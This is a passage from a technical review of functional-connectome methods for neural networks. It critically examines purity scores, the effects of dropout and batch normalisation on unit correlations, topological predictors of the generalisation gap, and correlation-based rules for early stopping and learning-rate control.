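| MNIST | 0.46–0.57 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.18–0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.49–0.53 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.19–0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.15–0.26 |

The ranges cover the four training methods. A rival did better in eight of the twelve cases, including all four on Fashion-MNIST.

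Songdechakraiwut and Wu conclude that a network processes each class through a distinct functional mechanism, much as the brain uses specialised mechanisms for different stimuli. The result supports a weaker claim, because births and deaths do not identify units. Two classes could rely on entirely different units and have identical summaries, or use the same units and have different summaries. For example, if the images in one class vary in fewer ways than the images in another, the same units may correlate more strongly on the less varied class.

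A purity near 0.5 also doesn't show how many classes the graphs distinguish. Suppose the classes formed five pairs, and the graphs separated the pairs perfectly but not the two classes within a pair. If the algorithm then split each pair at random into two clusters of equal size, the expected purity would be 0.56.

Deleting units gives more direct evidence of specialisation. In *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, Kerby, White and Moon (2024) looked for groups of units that share information when an MNIST network processes images that are mostly 4s and 9s. One group in the first hidden layer was associated with the output for the digit 4. Deleting the 50 units most closely tied to this group, a quarter of the layer, greatly reduced accuracy on image sets with many 4s and 9s but barely changed it on almost all other sets. The units of a second group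 mattered for more digits, so the specialisation was only partial.

### How pure are random clusters?

Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare their class results with a purity of 0.1, which they give as the score for random clusters. But 0.1 is the lowest possible purity for ten equally common classes, and it requires every cluster to contain every class equally often. Random clusters usually score higher because their mix of classes is uneven and purity counts the most common class in each cluster.

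The effect is easiest to calculate for two groups of 20 networks, sorted at random into two clusters of 20. If the first cluster contains $X$ networks from the first group, the second contains $20-X$, and the purity is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|X-10|}{20}, \qquad P(X=x) = \frac{\binom{20}{x}^2}{\binom{40}{20}}$$

An even split, with $X=10$, happens only about a quarter of the time. $X$ differs from 10 by 1.24 on average, so the expected purity is 0.5 + 1.24/20, or about 0.56.

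With ten groups of 20 graphs, a random cluster of 20 contains two graphs from each group on average, but about 4.2 from its most common group. The expected purity is therefore about 4.2/20 = 0.21, twice the figure that Songdechakraiwut and Wu cite. With four groups, the most common one contributes about seven graphs, which gives a purity of 0.35.

*Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) describes a standard way to correct such scores for chance, using the same model of random clusters with fixed sizes:

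$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

An adjusted score of 0 matches the random average, and 1 is perfect:

| Groups of 20 | Lowest possible purity | Expected purity of random clusters | Purity of Songdechakraiwut and Wu's method | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.5–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.7–0.8 |
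| 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.3–0.5 |

The correction makes the class results more modest, but both studies still found a real signal. Random clusters of two groups reach a purity of 0.80 less than once in 2,000 attempts, and random clusters of ten groups rarely exceed 0.25. The correction also shows why purities from the two studies should not be compared directly. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that purity can compare only results with the same number of clusters, because purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches 1 when every item has its own.

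Most scores for the entry-by-entry comparison are close to the random averages. Some are lower, which can happen when the clusters have very different sizes. With one cluster of 191 graphs and nine clusters of one graph each, purity is only about 0.15.

Scores near chance are unsurprising here, because the units of separately trained networks do not correspond. Kazanskii (2026), in *FlowGenesis*, paired the units of such networks to make their input weights, output weights and biases as similar as possible overall. Even after this matching, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.43 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.42 on CIFAR-10.

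The entry-by-entry comparison did noticeably better than chance in one case, with a purity of 0.51 for the four training methods on CIFAR-10. If one method strengthens correlations throughout the network, most entries rise regardless of how the units are ordered, so even this comparison can detect the change, as a plain histogram would.

### Why regularisation would change the correlations

Accurate clustering shows that the training methods produce different distributions of correlations, which the known effects of batch normalisation and dropout also give good reason to expect. Whether these differences matter for performance is a separate question. In the experiments by Songdechakraiwut and Wu, they had no visible effect on average accuracy, which was about the same for all four kinds of network.

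**Batch normalisation.** *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) studies networks before training. Without batch normalisation, the activation profiles in deep layers become multiples of one another, so their correlations approach 1 or −1. The paper proves that batch normalisation prevents this collapse in networks without a nonlinearity, and its experiments show the same with ReLU. The effect grows with depth, so it may have been small in the two connectome studies, where the fully connected parts of the networks had only two or three hidden layers. Its direction is consistent with the weaker groups that Zhang and colleagues found.

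Batch normalisation can also change the graph by shifting each unit's total, which affects how often the total is negative. In a trained network, the shift and rescaling are fixed for each unit, so they do not alter the correlation between two totals before ReLU. ReLU has no effect on totals that are always positive, but it weakens negative correlations between totals centred on zero. Some edges could therefore weaken even if the units still detect the same patterns.

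*ConwayNet* (2026) describes a similar problem when comparing MNIST networks with and without lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others. Activations were spread symmetrically around zero in the plain networks but were one-sided in the inhibited ones. Negative correlations would have added long-range shortcuts mainly to the plain networks' graphs, so the comparison used only positive correlations. Zhang and colleagues used absolute values, as did Songdechakraiwut and Wu, and both groups could have checked their results by using only positive correlations.

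Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a unit that detects vertical lines. Because this unit is sometimes off, other units have to learn to detect vertical lines too. Their activations should then correlate, which would explain the higher clustering that Zhang and colleagues measured.

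Kerby and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten pairs of networks for each of two depths. The networks in a pair started from the same weights, and one of them used dropout at 50%. To measure how much information the units in a layer share, they used total correlation, which is zero if all the units are independent and rises as they become more redundant:

| Network and layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
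|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, first | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two hidden layers, second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers, first | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three hidden layers, second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three hidden layers, third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the shared information in the later layers but slightly reduced it in the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple, sparse features that gain little from duplication. A graph that combines all layers, like those in both connectome studies, would mix these opposite effects, and the first layer often supplies most of the edges.

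*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half in small networks that had to work out whether certain sets of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Wider networks were less affected. The paper suggests that duplicating each feature across several units leaves room for fewer features.

Theory gives a more complicated picture. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from noisy examples. In their simplest case, two hidden units learn the same feature. With the random inputs they assume, the correlation between the units' weighted totals is

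$$r_{12} = c_1 c_2 + \tilde\Delta$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how closely each unit's weights match the teacher's, and $\tilde\Delta$ measures how much of the remaining noise the two units share. Dropout reduced both the match with the teacher and the shared noise, so the edge between these two units would become weaker. The units have only one feature to learn, however, so dropout cannot create any further duplication.

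When there are several features and as many units, the same theory predicts that strong dropout keeps the units from specialising, so each continues to respond equally to all the features. The units would then be highly correlated because they had failed to specialise, which is the opposite of how Zhang and colleagues interpret the tight groups in dropout networks. A correlation graph cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, since both predict strong edges.

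### Testing groups of units on new images

Any method that searches for groups of correlated units will find some, even if the correlations are partly random. Kazanskii checked for this in networks that add and remove units during training. He took 1,000 test examples, used half to sort the units into at most five groups, and recomputed the correlations on the other half without changing the groups. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, he kept the sign of the correlations, so units with opposite responses tend to end up in different groups.

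On the new examples, a Fashion-MNIST network had three prominent groups, and a network trained on news articles had clear blocks of similar units. The groups in a CIFAR-10 network were smaller and less coherent. Kazanskii suggests that more varied images lead to more varied responses. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about half the images correctly, so their weaker groups may partly result from poorer learning.

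Recomputing the correlations is a simple way to guard against groups of units that exist only in the images used to find them, and the regularisation studies could have done the same. But both halves of the data contained the same classes, so units that merely prefer the same class would pass this test too. Kazanskii also showed one representative network per dataset and judged the groups from their correlation matrices, without a numerical score. Repeating the test within single classes and across many networks would show whether the groups reflect more than shared class preferences.

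## Can the graph predict how well a network generalises?

A network that classifies 98% of its training images correctly but only 90% of new images has a generalisation gap of 8 percentage points. Researchers normally measure the gap with a test set, labelled examples that they keep out of training. Holding these examples back leaves the network less data to learn from, and developers who keep changing a design until it scores well end up fitting it to that test set. A third party can keep the test set secret and release scores only occasionally, but Corneanu and colleagues point out that maintaining and renewing such a set is expensive. If overfitting changes how units correlate, researchers could instead estimate the gap from the functional connectome, using only training data.

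### Loops as a sign of overfitting

In 2019, Corneanu et al. looked for signs of overfitting in the loops of a thresholded correlation graph. A very sparse graph has too few edges to form many loops, and in a very dense graph, filled triangles cover the loops. The number of loops therefore peaks at an intermediate density, which changes during training.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the peak moved towards sparser graphs until epoch 80 and then slightly back. After epoch 80, training accuracy kept rising while test accuracy fell slightly, so the reversal coincided with overfitting. LeNet, an early convolutional network, showed a similar pattern. On a scale where higher values appear to mean sparser graphs, its peak rose from below 0.5 at epoch 4 to 0.738 at epoch 8, then fell to 0.732 at epoch 30 and 0.702 at epoch 50. This reversal is small, and Corneanu et al. plot one curve per network in their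 supplementary results, so the plots do not show how much the turning point varies between training runs.

They also found that adversarial images produced a different loop curve from unaltered ones. Because a correlation requires many inputs, this method can detect a batch of adversarial images but not a single one. The supplement describes the unaltered images as training samples in the text but as test samples in a caption. If they were training samples, the curves may differ partly because the network had been trained on the unaltered images. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the persistent homology of activation graphs to detect inputs unlike the training data.

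### A linear formula for the gap

In 2020, Corneanu and colleagues moved from detecting overfitting to estimating its size. They summarised the loops of each network by two averages. If a graph has $C$ loops, and loop $i$ appears at distance $b_i$ and disappears at distance $d_i$, its average life $\lambda$ and average midlife $\mu$ are

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(d_i-b_i), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{d_i+b_i}{2}$$

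The ring of four units described earlier has one loop, which appears at 0.4 and disappears at 0.7. Its life is 0.3 and its midlife is 0.55. The estimated gap is a linear function of the two averages:

$$\widehat{\text{gap}} = c_1\lambda + c_2\mu + c_3$$

Subtracting this gap from the training performance gives the estimated test performance. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from a regression on other networks whose gaps are known, so the method still needs test data for those networks.

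Corneanu and colleagues tried the method on object recognition, semantic segmentation, and the recognition of facial action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles. They used three learning rates and trained on 100%, 50% or 30% of the training data to obtain a wide range of gaps. Networks with smaller gaps had loops with longer lives and lower midlives. The average correlation with the gap was −0.76 for life and 0.82 for midlife.

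The direction of the midlife result depends on the definition of distance. The printed formula uses the correlation itself, which would connect the least correlated units first, but according to the text, highly correlated units are connected, which requires a distance such as $1-|r|$. If that distance was used, networks that overfit less form their loops among more strongly correlated units.

The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points when the researchers left out one network at a time and predicted its test performance:

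| Task | Performance measure | Life alone | Midlife alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Accuracy | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Facial action units | F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 6.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Semantic segmentation | Overlap of the predicted and true regions, divided by their union | 5.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The paper gives 3.83 for facial action units with midlife alone, but its figures for the two architectures, 4.02 and 5.78, average 4.9.

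Corneanu and colleagues say these estimates are as accurate as measuring the error on a labelled test set, but for object recognition the test set would have to be very small. If a network's true accuracy is 80%, its score on $n$ random test images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$, and the average absolute error is about 0.8 times as large. An average error of 8.5 points therefore corresponds to a test set of about 14 labelled images. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the average error would be about 0.3 points.

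The paper also does not report the error from always guessing the average gap, so it is unclear how much the loops improve on that guess.

### Does the formula transfer?

Leaving out one network is a fairly easy test because the remaining networks can include near-copies of it. These have the same architecture, dataset, learning rate and amount of training data, and differ only in which images they trained on. Corneanu and colleagues therefore also left out whole datasets.

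For object recognition, they reported this test for four architectures. The average error was 10.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the same architectures when only one network was left out. Errors for individual combinations ranged from 4.8 to 22.5 points. A network with four convolutional layers had the largest errors, when the omitted dataset was CIFAR-100 (22.5) or a subset of ImageNet (21.8). For facial action units, the average error was 5.3 points, about the same as before. The face datasets probably resemble one another more than the object datasets, which range from house numbers to 200 categories of objects.

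Transfer to a new architecture remains untested. Corneanu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each architecture and did not apply any line to a different architecture. They describe the algorithm as applicable to any network, and one can compute life and midlife for a new architecture. But predicting the generalisation gap from them requires the three constants, and fitting those requires training many networks of that architecture and measuring their gaps.

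Test data also affected training in these experiments, because the researchers reduced the learning rate whenever test performance stopped changing. The experiments therefore did not reproduce the intended situation, in which no test data exist, although this does not put the gap into the formula directly.

### Results on the contest networks

Ballester and colleagues extended the method to larger networks from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The contest had eight tasks, each with a collection of trained networks, and the study used the first two. The first task contained 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10. The second contained 54 "network in network" models, another convolutional design, trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

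For each network, they computed topological summaries of the 20 samples of units. They then combined the 20 values of each summary by bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing 20 values with replacement). This reduces the random error from sampling units, but it cannot correct any bias from favouring the most active units.

A linear regression on half the networks then predicted the gaps of the other half. Ballester and colleagues repeated this for five random splits, using each half once for fitting and once for testing. They scored the predictions $\hat y_i$ against the true gaps $y_i$, whose mean is $\bar y$, by the coefficient of determination:

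$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Worse predictions have negative scores. Ballester and colleagues scored the measures of the three winning teams in the same way:

| Method | What it uses | $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 | $R^2$ on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballester and colleagues | Averages and standard deviations of births and deaths | 0.56 | 0.93 |
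| Interpex | Consistency of internal representations | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | Robustness to modified versions of the images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn | A graph of internal representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The correlation graphs were much more useful for the SVHN networks than for the CIFAR-10 networks. Their $R^2$ of 0.93 on SVHN leaves a typical error of about 26% of the standard deviation of the gaps, compared with about 66% for their $R^2$ of 0.56 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, they did significantly better than Always Generalize and BrAIn and did not differ significantly from Interpex. On CIFAR-10, they did significantly better than Interpex but far worse than Always Generalize, and did not differ significantly from BrAIn.

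The comparison somewhat favours the correlation graphs, because Ballester and colleagues tried eleven combinations of summaries, each with connected pieces, loops or both, and reported the best of these 33 versions for each task. The best version for SVHN used only the average and standard deviation of the loops' births and deaths. The same version scored 0.37 on CIFAR-10, where the best one also used connected pieces and squared values. Someone with a new kind of network would not know in advance which version to choose.

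### Depth as an alternative explanation

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the average and standard deviation of the deaths, the networks clustered neatly by depth. The CIFAR-10 networks separated into those with one and those with three convolutional blocks, and the SVHN networks into those with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers. The paper acknowledges that depth also strongly influences the gap. The summaries could therefore predict the gap partly because they reflect a network's depth, which can be determined without the graph by counting layers.

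Depth alone can produce a high $R^2$. Suppose networks with six, nine and twelve layers are equally common and have average generalisation gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points at each depth. The variance between the three averages is 16.7 and the variance within each group is 2.25. Using the average gap at each depth as the prediction for every network of that depth would give an $R^2$ of 16.7/(16.7 + 2.25) = 0.88.

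A graph can reflect depth without containing any information about learning. In the untrained networks that Daneshmand and colleagues studied, for example, correlations strengthened with depth.

Ballester and colleagues report that, among networks of the same depth, higher average deaths and lower standard deviations go with better performance. This is the best evidence that the graphs contain information beyond depth, but it comes from a visual comparison. The paper gives no $R^2$ within a single depth and no score for a prediction from depth alone. Other differences between the networks, such as the number of fully connected layers, may also contribute to the pattern.

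Their explanation is that high death values mean weak correlations, so the units have learned more varied features and the network should generalise better. A finding about dropout seems to contradict this. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, but Zhang and colleagues found that it left fewer connected pieces at the same threshold, which implies stronger correlations and lower death values. In the 2020 result, better generalisation was also associated with stronger correlations, at least within loops.

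### Controlling for depth and other settings

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) warns that a measure can correlate strongly with generalisation without capturing its cause. It proposes comparing networks that differ in only one setting, such as depth or batch size. For each group of such networks, the score is the number of pairs the measure ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. These scores are averaged for each setting. A measure that depended only on depth could score well when depth varied, but would score zero when only the batch size varied.

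A related topological measure did poorly when compared with a simpler predictor. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested persistent homology dimension, which describes the path of a network's weights during training rather than the correlations between its units. They trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes. For seven-layer networks on MNIST, two versions of the measure had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.88 with the generalisation gap. The learning rate divided by the batch size, which involves no topology, had a stronger rank correlation of −0.98.

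Tan and colleagues then used partial correlation to control for the learning rate at each batch size. For most batch sizes, the learning rate could explain the association between the gap and the version based on ordinary distances between weights. The association was more robust for the version based on differences in loss, but on CIFAR-10 its rank correlation with the gap was −0.31, whereas an earlier study had reported a positive one. For some architectures and datasets, both versions also failed to identify networks that had been given a deliberately bad starting point and generalised poorly as a result.

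These results do not show that correlation graphs fail too, but the same analysis could account for depth. Suppose a graph summary has a correlation of 0.85 with the gap, and both have a correlation of 0.9 with depth. The partial correlation between the summary and the gap is then

$$\frac{0.85-0.9\times0.9}{1-0.9^2} = 0.21$$

Most of the apparent association would therefore be due to depth.

### Would simple averages work as well?

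Even a prediction that worked at a fixed depth might not need topology. Ballester and colleagues note that the deaths of connected pieces come from the edges of the spanning tree, so the average death is 1 minus the average correlation in the tree. Each loop's birth and death are also distances between pairs of units, so the averages for loops are averages over a selection of correlations.

The summaries depend on the overall strength of the correlations. If every distance in a graph became 10% shorter, the average birth, death, life and midlife would all fall by 10%, even though the connections would be arranged in the same way. Dividing all distances by their median before computing the summaries would remove this effect.

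Ballester and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. Averages and standard deviations predicted the gap best, while summaries that emphasise the longest-lived loops and pieces did worse. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short-lived features matter too, contrary to a common assumption in topological data analysis. The successful summaries may instead mainly measure the general level and spread of the correlations. Neither they nor Corneanu and colleagues tested this by predicting the gap from the mean and standard deviation of all the correlations.

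A similar problem arose in *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025), which used total persistence, the sum of all the lives, as part of a measure of dataset complexity. A later check across 27 datasets found that the logarithm of total persistence correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the dataset's diameter, so the measure mostly reflected how spread out the data were. Correlation distances cannot exceed 1, which limits this effect in a connectome, but their average can still differ between networks.

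### Work since 2023

No study published since Carpay's 2023 comparison of sampling methods appears to have tried to repeat the prediction of the generalisation gap from correlation graphs. Liu and Wang tracked such graphs alongside prediction accuracy during training, but did not predict the gap. They found that accuracy rose quickly until the graph's structure changed abruptly, then rose more slowly.

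*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.82 for a linear relationship between total persistence and the generalisation gap in 50 ResNet-18 networks. It computed persistence from the loss landscape, which describes how the error changes with the weights, so the result does not replicate the work on correlation graphs. The networks also differed in learning rate, batch size and how the training images were modified, any of which could affect both persistence and the gap.

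The generalisation gap can also be estimated without topology. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) derives an estimate from a mathematical analysis of training. In its experiments, the estimate stayed close to the true gap throughout training, though it was somewhat less accurate on the image task CIFAR-2.

Researchers could use the contest networks to test correlation graphs more rigorously. They could fit the formula to SVHN networks with six and nine convolutional layers, predict the generalisation gaps of those with twelve, and compare the errors with those of predictions from depth and from the mean and standard deviation of the correlations. They could then use the six contest tasks that Ballester and colleagues did not use to test whether the same formula works for other architectures and datasets.

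## Can the graph guide training and pruning?

Researchers have also used functional connectomes and similar graphs to decide when to stop training a network, how large its training steps should be, and which units to remove. A graph is useful for these purposes if it leads to better decisions than a simpler signal would, even if it doesn't explain how the network works. Tests of these methods therefore need strong baselines that take little compute.

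### Stopping when the graph settles

Early stopping ends training before a network overfits. Researchers usually hold back some labelled examples as validation data and stop training once the network's error on them, the validation loss, no longer falls. Wu and colleagues replaced the validation loss with a measure of how much the connectome changes, an idea they took from research on changing correlations in the brain.

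After each epoch, they compute the connectome from the training images and sort its deaths, the edge weights outside the maximum spanning tree. If $d_l^{(t)}$ is the $l$-th smallest death after epoch $t$, the change since the previous epoch is

$$D_t = \sum_l \left|d_l^{(t)} - d_l^{(t-1)}\right|$$

Monitoring begins after a burn-in period. An epoch makes progress only if its $D_t$ is more than a threshold $\epsilon$ below the value at the last epoch that made progress. Training stops after a set number of consecutive epochs without progress, called the patience, and the rule returns the last epoch that made progress. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the patience is three epochs, and the monitored values of $D_t$ are 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.025, 0.024 and 0.022. The last three values are within 0.01 of 0.03, so training stops after the sixth value and the rule returns the epoch of the third.

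The formula adds up the differences, but the SciPy function that Wu and colleagues name in their appendix averages them. With 400 units, the sum is 79,401 times the average, so anyone repeating the experiment with the printed formula would need a very different threshold.

They trained 100 networks per experiment for 50 epochs and applied the rule with every combination of burn-in and patience. The table shows the average results with $\epsilon = 0.01$. A negative number of epochs means the connectome rule stopped earlier, and a positive accuracy difference, in percentage points, means it was more accurate.

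| Data and layers | Epochs, compared with validation loss | Accuracy, compared with validation loss | Epochs, compared with functional persistence | Accuracy, compared with functional persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5%/5% split | −2.95 | +1.57 | −9.03 | −1.03 |
| MNIST, 9%/1% split | −3.01 | −0.73 | −8.89 | −1.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5%/5% split | −3.26 | +0.70 | −17.17 | −1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 9%/1% split | −3.79 | −1.15 | −17.24 | −1.34 |
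| CIFAR-10, fully connected layers | −0.41 | +0.95 | −3.52 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected layers | −0.31 | +1.18 | −1.58 | +0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers | −0.46 | +0.64 | −5.33 | −0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional layers | −0.74 | +0.82 | −8.86 | −0.10 |

Functional persistence, which Zhang and Lin introduced in 2024, is an alternative measure that can also stop training without validation data. According to Wu and colleagues, it too starts from a graph of correlated activations and uses persistent homology to find its loops, but it summarises each graph separately instead of comparing successive graphs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks stopped by this measure trained for much longer than those stopped by the connectome rule and were more accurate. Combining the columns shows that they were also more accurate than networks stopped by validation loss with the 9%/1% split,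 by about 0.3 points on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

### How much of the gain comes from extra data?

The splits in the table show how the validation-loss method divided its data. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Wu and colleagues simulated a shortage of data by using only 10% of the training images, or 6,000. With the connectome rule, the network trained on all 6,000. With the validation-loss method, it trained on 3,000 and validated on the other 3,000 under the 5%/5% split, and trained on 5,400 under the 9%/1% split.

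The connectome rule used the same 6,000 images in both comparisons, so the choice of split could not affect its accuracy. On MNIST, its lead of 1.57 points became a deficit of 0.73 points because the competing networks improved. Networks trained for all 50 epochs reached 92.80% with the 5%/5% split and 94.92% with the 9%/1% split, a gain of 2.12 points from more training images alone. This gain is larger than the original lead, so the choice of stopping epoch probably reduced accuracy.

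The extra data also distort the comparison of epoch counts. With batches of 32, an epoch takes 188 training steps for 6,000 images but 94 for 3,000. A network that stops three epochs earlier can therefore have trained for more steps.

The method has the advantage of using every labelled example for training, but so does any stopping rule that needs no validation data, such as a fixed number of epochs. In the colour photograph experiments, networks stopped by the connectome rule trained on the full training set, while those stopped by validation loss trained on 90% of it. The gains of 0.64 to 1.18 points may therefore also come partly from the extra images.

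Wu and colleagues also report that their method is faster than computing validation loss, taking 1.22 seconds per epoch compared with 1.58. But the 1.58 seconds includes moving the validation data between processors. When the data are already in the graphics processor's memory, computing validation loss takes 1.05 seconds, which is faster than their method.

### Threshold and confidence intervals

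The results depend on $\epsilon$, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is an arbitrary choice. Each cell gives the differences in epochs and accuracy compared with validation loss:

| Threshold | MNIST, 5%/5% split | MNIST, 9%/1% split | CIFAR-10, fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +5.2, +2.48 | +4.6, +0.25 | +9.5, +1.08 |
| 0.001 | −2.1, +2.19 | −2.4, −0.04 | +2.4, +0.91 |
| 0.01 | −3.0, +1.57 | −3.0, −0.73 | −0.4, +0.95 |
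| 0.1 | −0.9, +2.09 | −0.8, −0.39 | −0.6, +0.07 |

On CIFAR-10, only the threshold of 0.01 gives both earlier stopping and a clear gain in accuracy. Someone without validation data would have no obvious way to find that value.

At a threshold of 0.1, the graph probably doesn't affect which epoch the rule returns. The rule's results in all three columns are identical to those for the bottleneck distance, a different measure that records only the largest single change between two persistence diagrams. Neither measure probably ever fell by more than 0.1, so both rules always returned the epoch at which monitoring began. Even so, the networks were 2.09 points more accurate than those stopped by validation loss with the 5%/5% split, though they were 0.39 points less accurate with the 9%/1% split. The validation-loss results may also change with the threshold, but the pattern again suggests that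 extra data produced the gain.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow. With 50 epochs, there are 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 combinations of burn-in and patience, and the paper's formula treats them as independent samples. But they all come from the same training runs, and similar settings often stop at the same epoch. If they contained as much information as 50 independent samples, the intervals would be five times as wide. The interval for the fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, which runs from 0.32 to 0.51 epochs earlier, would then include zero.

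### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

An older stopping rule shows why simple baselines matter. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, proposed a topological measure based on a network's weights, without using activations. They divide every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, then find the maximum spanning tree of the weights in each layer. The neural persistence of a layer is

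$$\text{NP} = \left(\sum_{w \in \text{tree}} (1-w)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

They rescale this value for layer size, average it over the layers, and stop training when the average no longer rises.

Rieck and colleagues also introduced the grid of burn-in and patience settings that Wu and colleagues later used. They marked settings longer than half the training time as uncommon, and about half of the 1,275 combinations in the connectome experiments exceed that length. Rieck and colleagues' main comparison was fairer in one respect, because they did not add the validation data to the training data for their own method. On Fashion-MNIST, stopping by neural persistence ended training half an epoch earlier, on average, than stopping by validation loss, and accuracy was 0.08 points lower.

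They also tested a signal that takes less computation, the overall size of the weights, but it never triggered a stop in training. They took this to mean that neural persistence captured information hidden among the weights. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, found that a different simple signal worked. They trained 20 networks for each of 72 combinations of design and dataset. Within every combination, the logarithm of the variance of the weights explained at least 93% of the variation in neural persistence.

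Girrbach and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any arrangement but leaves the variance unchanged. Shuffling did not detectably change neural persistence in layers after the first. Using the variance to decide when to stop training led to 1.3 to 2.3 more epochs than using neural persistence, and the resulting accuracies differed by less than 0.02 points. They could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, possibly because they trained their networks with different settings. They then designed a topological measure that depends less on the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop.

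This finding does not apply directly to connectomes, which use activations. But the connectome rule also has a simple alternative, the average correlation. With 400 units, $D_t$ compares almost the full list of correlations at one epoch with the list at the next. If the sorted values all rise or all fall, the average difference between the lists equals the change in the average death, which nearly equals the change in the average correlation. Shuffling the connectome's entries would hardly affect $D_t$ either.

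Wu and colleagues showed that $D_t$ levelled off along with accuracy when they trained networks on slightly noisy images, and did not settle when the noise was so strong that the networks learned little. They did not test the average correlation, and they did not report whether the training loss, which every training run already computes, showed the same difference.

### Adjusting the learning rate

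The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. Training is unstable if the rate is too high and slow if it is too low. Most schedules lower the rate according to a fixed plan or when the loss stops falling. He and Songdechakraiwut instead adjust it according to how quickly the connectome is changing.

Their controller measures the distance between successive connectomes and smooths it over time. It then compares the smoothed distance $\tilde\delta_t$ with all its values so far:

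$$z_t = \frac{\tilde\delta_t - \operatorname{median}(\tilde\delta_1,\dots,\tilde\delta_t)}{\operatorname{MAD}(\tilde\delta_1,\dots,\tilde\delta_t)+\tau}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, and $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $z_t$ stays above a threshold for several epochs, the controller lowers the learning rate to counter possible instability. If $z_t$ stays below the threshold, the controller raises the rate or, late in training, lowers it slightly. For CIFAR-10, it multiplies the rate by 0.85, 1.20 and 0.985 in these three cases. The controller applies these changes on top of an ordinary schedule that lowers the rate after every step.

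The controller reacts slowly. For CIFAR-10, the smoothed distance gives the newest measurement a weight of 4%, so a lasting change in the connectome takes about 17 of the 50 epochs to have half its full effect. The method also has 16 settings for the controller and its underlying schedule, and He and Songdechakraiwut used different values for different datasets. For example, the upper limit on the combined multiplier was 6 for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 1.7 for Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The user still has to choose an initial rate.

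The table shows how much higher or lower the test error was with other methods than with the controller using persistent graph homology. Positive values mean the controller had the lower error. Bold marks results whose reported 95% interval excludes zero. ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain graphs of protein structures. Their results are for a graph convolutional network, one of the two graph-processing networks tested.

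| Alternative | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | ENZYMES | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine schedule (smooth decrease) | **+7.8%** | **+9.6%** | **−8.4%** | +5.5% | +1.4% |
| Step schedule (sudden cuts) | **+5.9%** | **+9.6%** | **+2.8%** | **+15.3%** | **+6.1%** |
| Constant rate | **+11.7%** | **+10.7%** | −3.3% | 0% | +2.5% |
| DoG | +18.4% | **+15.3%** | −7.4% | −15.0% | +9.1% |

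DoG (distance over gradients) sets the learning rate from how far the weights have moved and how large the gradients have been. It ran with its default settings on every dataset. The controller did well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the cosine schedule was better on Mini-ImageNet. On the protein data, the controller was not clearly better than a constant learning rate.

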